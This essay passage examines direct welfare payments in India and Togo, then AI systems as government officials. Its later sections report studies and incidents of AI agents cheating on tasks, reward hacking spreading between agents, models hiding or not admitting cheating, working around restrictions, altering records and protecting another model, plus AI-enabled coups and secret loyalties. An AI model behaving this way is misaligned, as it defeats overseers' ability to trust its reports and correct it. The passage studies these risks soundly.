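A direct payment system has four parts. A register gives each person a unique identity, usually tied to fingerprints or other biometrics so that nobody can enrol twice. The government links each identity to a bank or mobile-money account. A rule determines who qualifies and how much they receive. The treasury then sends the money directly to the account, without any local official handling it.

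Direct payments can prevent some of the theft from India's rural employment scheme, which guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year. In an example from Muralidharan and colleagues, a worker earns 100 rupees. The official who keeps the attendance list reports 150, pays the worker 90 and pockets the other 60. If the 150 goes straight to the worker, the official can no longer skim her wages. He could still ask her for a share of the extra 50, but he would need her cooperation. Ghost workers, who exist only on the list, cannot collect payments that require a fingerprint.

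Biometric checks don't stop other kinds of theft. A fingerprint shows who someone is but not whether she qualifies, so a family that hides its income will pass every check. An official can still demand a bribe to put someone on the list, and he may be able to charge more once a place on it reliably brings in money. Whoever hands over the benefit can also keep part of it. For example, a ration dealer can scan a customer's finger correctly and then give her four kilos of rice instead of five. In a later review, *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) call this "quantity fraud", as distinct from "identity fraud".

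Direct payments do not always keep out middlemen. In 2020 the *Indian Express* reported that middlemen in the state of Jharkhand had worked with school and bank staff to enroll adults as schoolchildren and take much of their scholarship money, which the government had paid directly into bank accounts.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh, fingerprints in Jharkhand

Andhra Pradesh, a state of 85 million people at the time, used to send wages for the employment scheme through district and subdistrict offices to post office accounts. Workers who could not read often gave their passbooks to the official who kept the attendance list, and he withdrew the cash in bulk. From 2010 the state introduced a new system in eight districts, with 112 randomly chosen subdistricts getting it about two years before another 45. Banks issued cards that stored people's fingerprints. A payment agent in the village,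 ideally a local woman unrelated to any official, checked each person's fingerprint against the card and paid out the cash.

After two years only about half of payments used the cards, but leakage from the wage scheme had fallen by 12.7 percentage points, from roughly 31% to 18%. Households earned 24% more from the scheme while government spending on it stayed the same. Workers received their wages six to ten days sooner. The reduction in leakage was worth $38.5 million a year, and the system cost $4 million. The share of households working on the scheme rose by 7 percentage points, apparently because officials could no longer claim wages for people who had done nothing and so gave some of them real work.

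Within the villages that switched, payments arrived sooner for everybody, but only people with cards received more money. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that the new payment agents made delivery faster and the fingerprints reduced fraud. However, cards were not randomly assigned, so people with them may have differed from those without.

Starting in 2016, Jharkhand introduced a stricter system that required people buying subsidised grain to prove their identity at the shop with Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity number. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), again using a randomised rollout, found that the check did not reduce leakage by itself. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and people who had not already linked an Aadhaar number lost about 10% of their benefits.

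In 2017 the state began using the shops' electronic records to calculate how much grain each dealer should have left, and it cut the dealer's next delivery by that amount. Leakage then fell substantially, but dealers who had already sold the missing grain passed some of the shortage on to customers. Genuine recipients bore between about a fifth and a third of the cut, and the state soon abandoned the policy. Between 2016 and 2018 it also cancelled ration cards that supposedly belonged to nonexistent households. The news site The Wire reports that close to 88% of the cancelled cards in the researchers' survey belonged to genuine households.

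| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions in cash | Subsidised food |
| Scale of experiment | 157 subdistricts, 19 million people | 132 subdistricts, 15 million people |
| Who handed it over | A new payment agent | The same ration dealer |
| If the check was impossible | Payment against a paper list | A code sent by phone, which few could use |
| Leakage | Down 41% for wages and 47% for pensions | No change until the state cut deliveries |
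| Genuine recipients | Received more, with no loss of access | 1.5 to 2 million lost benefits at some point |

The same three economists ran both studies, and in their review they attribute the different results largely to implementation. Andhra Pradesh had a simple fallback that worked offline, whereas some people in Jharkhand had to make several trips to the shop. The type of theft also mattered. A fingerprint check can stop officials from claiming wages in other people's names, as they were doing in Andhra Pradesh, but it can't stop quantity fraud, in which a dealer gives people less than they are owed.

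Jean Drèze and other critics object that even this account is too favorable to Jharkhand. In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, they argue that the short-lived attempt to cut deliveries does not change their diagnosis of "pain without gain". They are right about the fingerprint check on its own. The later cuts did reduce theft, and they depended on the electronic records, but the state could not sustain that gain, so it is a weak argument for the system.

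### How much India has saved

India's government claims very large savings from direct payments. *DBT helped save ₹4.3L cr between FY15 and FY24* (Sahu, 2025) reports an official figure of 4.31 trillion rupees, or roughly $50 billion, over the ten financial years to March 2024. The finance ministry repeated this figure in June 2026 and said the system had transferred more than 50 trillion rupees in total, according to *'Direct Benefit Transfer' transforms welfare delivery* (IANS, 2026). In October, Prime Minister Narendra Modi claimed savings of nearly 5 trillion rupees in a speech covered in *Digital India plugged welfare leakages* (The Pioneer, 2026).

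*India's DBT* (Ministry of Finance, 2025), which summarises an assessment by the BlueKraft Digital Foundation, gives a more detailed breakdown of the savings, which it puts at 3.48 trillion rupees. This equals the 4.31 trillion minus the savings that Sahu reports for the final year, so it presumably runs to March 2023. Food rations account for 53% of the total, and the ministry credits these savings largely to Aadhaar-linked ration cards. But cancelling a card saves the same amount of grain whether it belonged to someone who didn't exist or to a family that had failed to link its number. In Jharkhand, most of the cancelled cards belonged to families that had failed to link their numbers. This doesn't establish what happened nationally, but it does show that money not spent is a poor measure of theft prevented.

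The best-known recalculation concerns India's cooking gas subsidy. Between April and December 2015, soon after the government began paying the subsidy into bank accounts, it spent 233 billion rupees less on it than in the same months of 2014. India's Comptroller and Auditor General attributed about 216 billion of this to lower subsidy rates, which had fallen with the price of oil, and only about 18 billion to people buying fewer subsidised cylinders. The reform did reduce fraud, and Muralidharan and colleagues cite an estimate that diversion of gas to the black market fell by 15% to 19%.

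BlueKraft's other evidence is even weaker. Its "Welfare Efficiency Index" nearly tripled between 2014 and 2023, but half of the index is cumulative savings, which would keep rising even if the system got worse. It also counts 1.76 billion beneficiaries, more than the population of India, so it must count many people more than once. A reliable national figure would require independent surveys of what people received, and Muralidharan and colleagues note that such surveys have become harder to obtain.

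Home Minister Amit Shah has said that every rupee the government sends to a poor person now reaches their bank account in full, according to IANS's *'Every rupee reaches the poor now'* (2026). Even if every transfer arrives in full, the account may belong to someone who does not qualify. Maharashtra state's Ladki Bahin scheme pays cash directly to women on low incomes. Outlook India's *Maharashtra Removes Over 92 Lakh Beneficiaries From Ladki Bahin Scheme After Verification* (2026) reports that a check of the list removed 9.2 million of 24.3 million recipients. Of those removed, about 1.6 million came from families with incomes above the limit, and about 442,000 more had a government employee in the household. Hindustan Times' *₹9,605 cr was paid to ineligible beneficiaries of Ladki Bahin scheme* (2026) reports that ineligible women received 96 billion rupees.

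Nearly 6.2 million of the women, however, came off the list because they had not completed an electronic identity check. Some were probably ineligible and saw no point in trying, and others may have qualified but struggled with the process. The number removed does not show how many were in each group. According to IANS's *Ladki Bahin scheme* (2026), the state government called reports of 9.2 million removals "factually incorrect and baseless" and promised that no eligible woman would lose her benefits. But it also said that more than 6 million applicants had missed the deadline.

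### Finding the poor with phone records

Deciding who qualifies for payments is hardest where governments cannot observe most people's incomes. They usually rely instead on a proxy means test, which predicts a household's consumption from things an interviewer can record, such as the quality of the house and the family's education and possessions. This requires surveying every household that might qualify.

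Togo had no such survey when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Its emergency programme, Novissi, paid people about $10 every two weeks by mobile money, at first mainly to informal workers around the capital. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers helped the government extend the programme to the countryside. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to pick the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. They then surveyed a sample of phone subscribers and trained a model to predict poverty from phone-use records. The programme had enough money for 29% of people in these cantons, so it paid those the model ranked poorest.

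The model missed 53% of the people who were actually in the poorest 29%, but every other method available to Togo at the time would have missed more. Paying whole prefectures would have missed 61% of them, paying whole cantons 67%, choosing people at random about 70%, and Novissi's original rule about informal work 78%.

For a hypothetical national programme, the phone model's advantage was smaller. It missed 50% of the poorest, compared with 48% for paying agricultural workers and 37% for an up-to-date proxy means test. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision dropped by 10% to 14%, which erased most of the model's gain over geographic targeting. The government would therefore have to keep surveying people to keep the model current.

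Two limitations make the results look better than they are. In the rural test, Aiken and colleagues measured "true" poverty with a proxy means test that explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption. The test also left out people without phones because they could not receive Novissi payments.

Later work has mostly confirmed that phone data are useful but less accurate than a good survey. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) describes a study that tried to identify ultra-poor households in Afghanistan. Combining phone records with survey data scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The phone model in rural Togo scored 0.70. *AllotNet* (2026) cites a national-scale cost comparison in Bangladesh by Aiken, Ashraf and others. It found that a proxy means test was more accurate, but phone data were more cost-effective for programmes that must screen very large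 populations. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that more flexible machine learning often improves targeting only modestly. More powerful AI may not help much, since people with very different incomes can use their phones in the same way.

### What a planetary system would need

In 2020, 962 separate cash programmes reached 1.36 billion people, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). The paper puts the cost of surveying a household in Ethiopia at about $13, adjusted for local prices. At that price, surveying two billion households would cost $26 billion, enough to pay 260 million of them $100 each.

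Poor information also makes the payments more expensive, because some of the money goes to people who do not need it. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) uses household surveys from 23 countries where about half of the world's poor live. It estimates that reducing extreme poverty in those countries to 1% of the population would cost about $170 billion a year with the information governments could realistically have. This is 5.5 times what it would cost if governments knew every household's income exactly, but only about a fifth of the cost of paying everyone. In this case, a planetary government could carry out the policy without better information, though having it would save a great deal of money.

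India has shown that one register can cover more than a sixth of humanity. It had issued nearly 1.3 billion Aadhaar numbers by 2021. At about that time, the World Bank estimated that a billion people elsewhere had no official proof of identity. Its 2025 figures show about 1.3 billion adults without a bank or mobile-money account, and the International Telecommunication Union counted 2.2 billion people offline that year. These groups overlap and are shrinking, but they include many of the people a payment programme would most need to reach.

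Preventing people from enrolling twice also gets harder as a register grows. If comparing two people's biometrics wrongly finds a match with probability *f*, a newcomer to a register of *N* people will have about *N* × *f* false matches. To keep false matches below one per thousand newcomers with 8 billion people enrolled, *f* must be below one in 8 trillion, about six times stricter than for India. Aadhaar combines ten fingerprints with scans of both eyes, which makes very low error rates possible, so this is probably an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

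Appeals are a harder problem, although the volume is manageable. If 1% of the world's people had a payment wrongly stopped each month, there would be 80 million cases. About 180,000 officials could handle them if each decided 20 a day, and AI could greatly reduce that number. But someone whose fingerprints have worn away through manual work has to prove who she is to a system that has just failed to recognise her. Andhra Pradesh solved this by letting trusted local officials vouch for people, which brought back a little of the discretion that the cards were supposed to remove. Without that discretion, a global system would repeat the mistakes of Jharkhand, or of the automated welfare-fraud checks in the Netherlands and Australia.

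People would also have to trust whoever held the register. In 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare and taxes but barred private companies from demanding it. International bodies have a more mixed record. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the UN refugee agency had collected personal data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that Bangladesh had shared the data with Myanmar, the country they had fled. The agency replied that it had asked for consent, but many of the refugees interviewed said nobody had told them their data would be shared.

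A planetary government could pay people through national registers instead of keeping a single register itself. It would then depend on national governments to report who exists and who is poor, and a government that received more money for more poor people would have a reason to report poor people who don't exist.

### The new intermediaries

Direct transfers hardly changed the number of intermediaries in Andhra Pradesh, although India's government describes such transfers as "eliminating intermediaries" (Digital India, *Direct Benefit Transfer*). Money had gone through the district, the subdistrict and the post office. Under the new system, it went through a bank, a technology firm and a village payment agent, and the bank and the firm shared a 2% commission. Some local officials tried to influence who became the agent.

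The new intermediaries probably stole less partly because they controlled less of the process. The official who kept the attendance list could no longer handle the money, and the agent who paid it out could not change how much work the list recorded. Stealing by inflating the list now usually required both of them to cooperate, and often the worker too. A government could separate these jobs without biometrics, but the fingerprints made it harder for one person to do both secretly.

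Digital payment concentrates power at the top. Somebody has to run the register, write the rule for who qualifies and operate the software that applies it. In Becker and Stigler's terms, *b*, the gain from misconduct, falls for the village official but becomes very large for the people who run the system. They could redirect small amounts from millions of accounts or stop payments to a whole region. They are few enough to watch closely and pay well, which is harder to do with 1,500 magistrates. But if they act on the ruler's orders, watching them more closely will not help the people whose payments stop. Under a planetary government, those people would have no other state to turn to.

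## AI systems as officials

Governments that used cameras, fingerprint readers and direct payments still relied on people for tasks such as excusing absences and deciding who qualified for a benefit. A government could instead appoint AI officials, which are AI systems that make and carry out administrative decisions in place of human officials. An AI official has no salary to supplement and no relatives to enrich, so it would probably not take the opportunities that made Qing magistrates rich. But it could still act against the ruler's wishes, either because its training gave it tendencies that conflict with them or because somebody else had influenced it.

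### Why AI officials might obey

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the fullest case for obedient AI officials in *AGI and Lock-in*. They ask whether an institution staffed by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, which would require its staff to stay loyal. They assume that AI can do all the relevant work at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

Their argument relies on things an institution can do to software but not to people. The institution can copy a system that has proved reliable. Before giving a system a post, it can test the system in thousands of simulated situations, including crises in which the system would gain from disloyalty. It may be able to examine the system's internal computations for signs that the system is trying to detect whether it is being tested. The institution can restore the system to an earlier, tested state as often as it likes,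 so that long service does not gradually change the system's aims.

Some jobs need months of accumulated context, which frequent resets would destroy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that copies of the AI that have seen less of the case supervise this work. These copies could block a catastrophic decision, though they could not judge every decision. When it is unclear what the institution's goals imply, it could start several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts, and let them compare their conclusions. If they still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose a safe option, even if it was not the best one.

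Testing would still leave gaps, because simulating a crisis that unfolds over years takes a lot of resources. A disloyal system could behave well until a real crisis occurred.

The scheme depends on alignment, which means making AI pursue the intended aims. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem, but argue that an institution without serious rivals would only need to solve an easier version. It could use AI no more capable than people, and it could run slow, expensive checks because no competitor would get ahead by skipping them. An established planetary government would therefore benefit more than any existing state, but a state still trying to unite the world would not benefit, because it would have rivals while building the system.

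Other writers think AI officials may be dangerously obedient. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI could replace them with a workforce loyal to one person, much as copies of the chief executive replace the managers in Patel's imagined firm. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, warn that AI agents in the American government "may be perfectly obedient" to the president. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, partly because a later administration could prosecute them. They also leak information, which is how the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI officials won't refuse illegal orders or leak unless the law requires it.

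Perfectly obedient AI officials would make it harder for the public to control a ruler, though the ruler might see them as the end of the principal-agent problem. The ruler is also supposed to be the public's agent, and officials who refuse orders or leak information are one of the public's few ways of checking on him.

The argument from obedience depends on alignment working, but Forethought's warning about coups applies even if alignment fails, because a ruler could also seize power with AI that only appeared loyal. Such a coup might succeed until the AI systems took power for themselves.

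### Several masters at once

A magistrate officially served one court, but several parties could influence an AI official. Its developer could shape its behaviour in training, before a ministry received it and wrote its instructions. The company that ran its computers could alter it or switch it off, and a member of the public sending it requests might find wording that made it approve a bad claim.

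Even the official instructions may conflict. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders. Human officers could face the same conflict, but they would probably resolve it in different ways.

Forethought also worries about secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order its systems to make the next generation secretly favor his interests, and that generation could pass the preference on to its successors. Current systems can deceive users, but Forethought considers this deception basic and easy to detect. It expects detection to become much harder if the company has more capable AI than its auditors have.

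A ruler who bought AI officials to avoid depending on 1,500 magistrates could therefore end up depending on one supplier. The ruler could instead employ the developers directly. They would be few enough to watch closely but able to do harm everywhere, like the people who run a central payment system.

### Governing through paperwork

An intermediary can also gain power without disobeying anyone. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that a ruler can keep the formal right to decide while real control passes to whoever selects his information and drafts his decisions. Niu compares each of three cases from Chinese history with a feature of modern AI.

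Near the end of the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some said nothing, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao secretly had the last group prosecuted, and the others became too frightened to contradict him. Niu compares this with training AI on human ratings. Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree with users who are wrong. The comparison is loose, since Zhao Gao was preparing a revolt and a model can flatter without a plan, but in both cases the ruler stops hearing what he would not like.

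Under the Tang, emperors who needed to send military orders quickly used court eunuchs to bypass the slower civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If a report of famine reached him only after he had approved a campaign, it could not affect his decision, even though nobody had altered it. Niu sees a similar power in AI systems that search an archive and show the reader only the few documents they rank as most relevant.

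The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep power for himself, which left the throne with far more paperwork than one person could handle. Later emperors relied on grand secretaries, who attached a slip with a suggested reply to each document. Approving a suggestion was much easier than rejecting it, because an emperor who rejected it had to work out a reply of his own.

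The Ming example is probably the most relevant to AI. If 80 million officials sent a human ruler 1,600 cases a day and he worked ten hours, he would have about 22 seconds for each. He would have to approve most of the drafts without checking them, so the system that wrote them would largely set policy.

However, an ambitious Ming secretary needed allies among the eunuchs, who often wrote out the emperor's approval for him. The Qing emperors later bypassed the usual channels by reading palace memorials themselves. A ruler with AI could similarly read a random sample of files in full, or have systems from different developers search the same archive and compare what each left out.

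Niu also tested the theory on ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. If capable administrations deal with failures quietly, countries that improve their online public services should afterwards have fewer publicly reported AI failures. Niu compared each country with itself over time, using a UN index of online services that runs from 0 to 1 and a public database of AI incidents. A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with about a 10 percentage point lower chance of any recorded incident the following year.

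This is weak evidence. The main estimate, from 80 country-years, is significant only at the 10% level. A second version is significant at the 5% level, but it has to exclude every country whose record never changed, which leaves only six. The index measures online services instead of the use of AI in government, and the database also includes failures outside government. Niu also acknowledges that capable states may report fewer failures because they have fewer. The theory depends much more on the historical cases than on these figures.

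Control over what a ruler reads is more dangerous when one person makes all the decisions. Harari told SpotMedia that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". This is conjecture, but it seems plausible as long as the other institutions do not all rely on the same AI. If it is right, AI officials would be especially risky in a planetary dictatorship, because an AI could gain control of the planet by manipulating one person.

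### How AI agents behave now

Current AI agents sometimes cheat, though how often varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up shared storage, deleted a file another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

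The best of these rates would be impressive for a human bureaucracy, although nobody has run the same test on magistrates. At planetary scale, even that rate would produce a lot of misconduct. Eighty million officials deciding 20 cases a day would make 1.6 billion decisions a day. If one in a thousand offered an opportunity to cheat, AI officials would cheat about 13,000 times a day at Astra's rate and about a million times a day at Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

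This kind of cheating usually earns a better score rather than money. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model follows the people it is meant to serve or the grader, the automated process that scores its work. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents describing the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

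The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when they indicated that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had apparently made the model more responsive to cues about what would score well. Released models also go through safety training, so these percentages do not describe the models a government would buy. They do suggest that an AI official might serve whoever designs the scoring instead of whoever gives the orders. The Qing court had a similar problem with magistrates, who focused most on the duties it judged them on.

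AI agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents could submit correct code, report the fault, or cheat to pass the test, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

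Catching attempts to cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 attempts, but 34% of the agents that saw these attempts in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked better, keeping the cheating rate in the networks at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

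This is worrying for government, which relies on precedent. AI officials would constantly read one another's accepted decisions, and one improper approval could become a precedent for thousands more. The faulty test also resembles a target that officials cannot honestly meet, like the pollution targets that led Chinese cities to falsify their readings. But Vaid studied only programming, planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and found large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

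A government could not rely on AI officials to admit wrongdoing. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Misconduct has also occurred outside controlled tests. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's assessment of incidents in cybersecurity exercises, published a month earlier, found that Claude kept to its assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop them, and never tried to conceal what it had done. This looks more like an overzealous official than a corrupt one. But in other Anthropic case studies, agents altered records, hid a code change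 or mislabelled a transcript, and some disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another model.

The evidence suggests that AI officials would be much less susceptible to bribery than human ones. They would be more likely to report false results to meet a goal than to take bribes, like the magistrates who reported nonexistent farmland when the Yongzheng emperor made them compete to find more.

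### When every official makes the same mistake

Copies of one AI are more likely than human officials to all make the same mistake. Suppose a new kind of case comes up and each official, human or AI, has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the rule. If a million people make independent mistakes, about 10,000 of them will get it wrong, give or take 100. If a million copies reason identically, the expected number of errors is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that none will get it wrong and a 1% chance that all of them will.

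Most real cases lie between these extremes. If each of *N* officials is wrong with probability *e*, and ρ is the correlation between any two officials' errors, the standard deviation of the share who are wrong is

√(*e*(1 − *e*)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)).

Adding officials reduces the variation in the overall error rate that comes from independent errors, but not the variation that comes from correlated ones. If each of a million officials has a 1% chance of error, and the correlation between any two officials' errors is only 0.1, the number who err has a standard deviation of about 31,000, compared with 100 if the errors are independent.

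Correlated mistakes also make second opinions less useful. If three officials are each wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 0.7% of the time, or 0.1% with five officials. But if the voters are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 5% of the time however many vote. Finnveden and colleagues accept that redundancy removes only uncorrelated errors. Giving each copy a different summary of the facts might make some of their mistakes independent, but it would not remove a fault they all acquired in training.

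Human officials' mistakes are correlated too, since they read the same rules and often share the same prejudices. Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, known as Robodebt, shows how automation can make this correlation much worse. The scheme used a simple formula rather than AI, and spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and then lost her job would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was claiming benefits. The scheme would send her a debt notice and, as Niu points out, leave her to prove it wrong. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about 470,000 debts.

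Keeping people in the process does not necessarily stop errors from being correlated, because officers who all defer to the same risk score will share its mistakes. Niu describes how the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims, with dual nationality as one of the signs. Officers could in theory review each file, but in practice they treated the families that the model flagged as presumed fraudsters.

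A single update can correct an error shared by every copy of an AI system, whereas retraining millions of human officials would take years. But somebody has to notice the error first, which is harder when every office makes it. An applicant whose valid claim is refused has evidence of a mistake if a neighbouring office accepts the same claim, but if every office refuses it, the refusal looks like policy.

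A government could reduce the correlation by using AI from several developers, as Forethought recommends for critical systems, but it would lose some of the benefit of having copies. Patel expects copies to communicate almost perfectly because they share one mind, and systems trained by different companies would misunderstand one another more often. They might also stop being independent if they copied one another's decisions.

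### Albania's AI minister

In the best-known attempt to appoint an AI official, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made Diella a minister in September 2025 to fight corruption in public procurement. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that the national information agency originally built Diella as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella therefore depended on at least the prime minister, the agency and two foreign companies.

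A year later, the agency was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, had already called Diella a smokescreen for the misuse of public funds. Rama continued to defend Diella in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, presenting it as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

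The allegations concern the agency and do not show that Diella favoured a dishonest bidder. Finding out whether Diella has reduced corruption in procurement would require comparing prices and the number of bidders before and after its appointment. But the affair illustrates how the principal-agent problem can shift to the people who build and maintain an AI minister. If they can take bribes, the minister's inability to do so gives little protection against corruption.

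An honest AI minister would also depend on the bids it received. Suppose three companies could each do a job for 80, but agree that one will bid 100 and the others 120. Software that picks the lowest bid will correctly choose 100 every time. It might detect the pattern after enough tenders, but somebody would then have to investigate the companies.

### Which of the old loyalty devices still work

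Resetting an AI official resembles rotating a magistrate, and some evidence suggests that it works. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect had disappeared. As with rotation, the replacement has less local knowledge, although an AI can leave fuller notes. But rotation also brought in a different person, whereas a reset brings back the same system, along with any faults from its training.

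Rulers recruited foreigners and slaves because they had few local ties, and an AI official has even fewer. But the mamluks, who were slave soldiers, were dangerous to their rulers because of their ties to one another. Current AI agents can pick up bad habits from other agents, and in Anthropic's case studies some tried to protect another model. A workforce of copies might therefore have a similar problem.

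Shared training carries over to AI better than any other device, because a developer can shape an AI's behaviour far more directly than the Confucian examinations shaped an official's. In both cases, though, training can instil principles that override loyalty to the ruler. Officials who believed in the doctrine resisted the Wanli emperor, and an AI trained to respect the law might likewise refuse a ruler's illegal order. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could report abuses to Congress automatically, which would make it serve the public better but make it a less faithful agent of the president. AI may also learn what its examiners reward without adopting the values they meant to teach, as Højmark and colleagues' results suggest.

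AI makes inspection much cheaper, particularly if the inspecting AI comes from a different developer than the officials. A ministry could test its AI officials by mixing invented cases with real ones. But Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes detect a test and change their behaviour, so the invented cases would have to be hard to tell from real ones.

The *residencia*, Spain's review of an official's whole term, could become far more powerful with AI officials, because an investigator could rerun their old decisions with one fact changed. If a claim failed when the applicant had two nationalities and succeeded when she had one, the investigator would have direct evidence of discrimination. No judge could do this with a human official, who would remember the case and have reason to answer differently the second time. The method requires the government to keep the exact version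 of the system that made each decision, along with all the inputs it used.

Pay and bonds carry over least well to AI officials. In Becker and Stigler's condition, an official stays honest because he would lose a good post or a deposit if caught cheating, but an AI official has no wages or savings to lose. A government could make the developer post a bond instead. If the developer stood to gain $10 billion from a hidden preference and the government had a 20% chance of catching it, the bond and the future profits the developer would forfeit would have to total at least $40 billion. With a 90% chance, about $1.1 billion would be enough. Such a bond would therefore be affordable only if the government were already good at finding hidden preferences.

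## Surveillance of populations and the quality of what rulers learn

A government that can watch its officials can use much the same cameras and software to watch everybody else. Surveillance can help a ruler control people, because those who expect to be caught are less likely to do what he forbids. He can also use it to learn what people need, what they think of him and how they would react to a new policy.

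When rulers use a surveillance system to control people, they can learn less from it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, China gave people a health code, usually green, yellow or red, that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or enter public places. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how officials in Henan province misused the codes in 2022, reportedly turning them red to stop depositors caught up in a rural banking scandal from travelling to a protest. This controlled the depositors, but a red code in Henan was no longer a reliable sign of possible infection.

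### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some of the best evidence on control comes from police purchases of facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined nearly three million Chinese government contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They found that when unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the technology there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

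It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather. When there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help to predict whether it will also break out in a particular prefecture. If facial recognition reduces unrest, weather that favours unrest should lead to less of it in prefectures that have already bought a lot of the technology.

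An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police had no clear effect either, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments.

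The evidence is good but not conclusive. Prefectures did not receive the technology at random, and the basic estimate is significant only at the 10% level, though controlling for population strengthens it. Unrest was also very unevenly spread. Prefectures averaged 2.4 events per quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few restless places may strongly influence the results. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI "(yet)". Their data end in 2020, and current systems may well be more effective.

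Other governments are buying the same technology. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import surveillance AI from China after unrest at home. The technology may help existing governments stay in power, but it doesn't obviously help a planetary government form, because the governments such a government would have to absorb are becoming stronger too.

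### Arresting opponents instead of buying support

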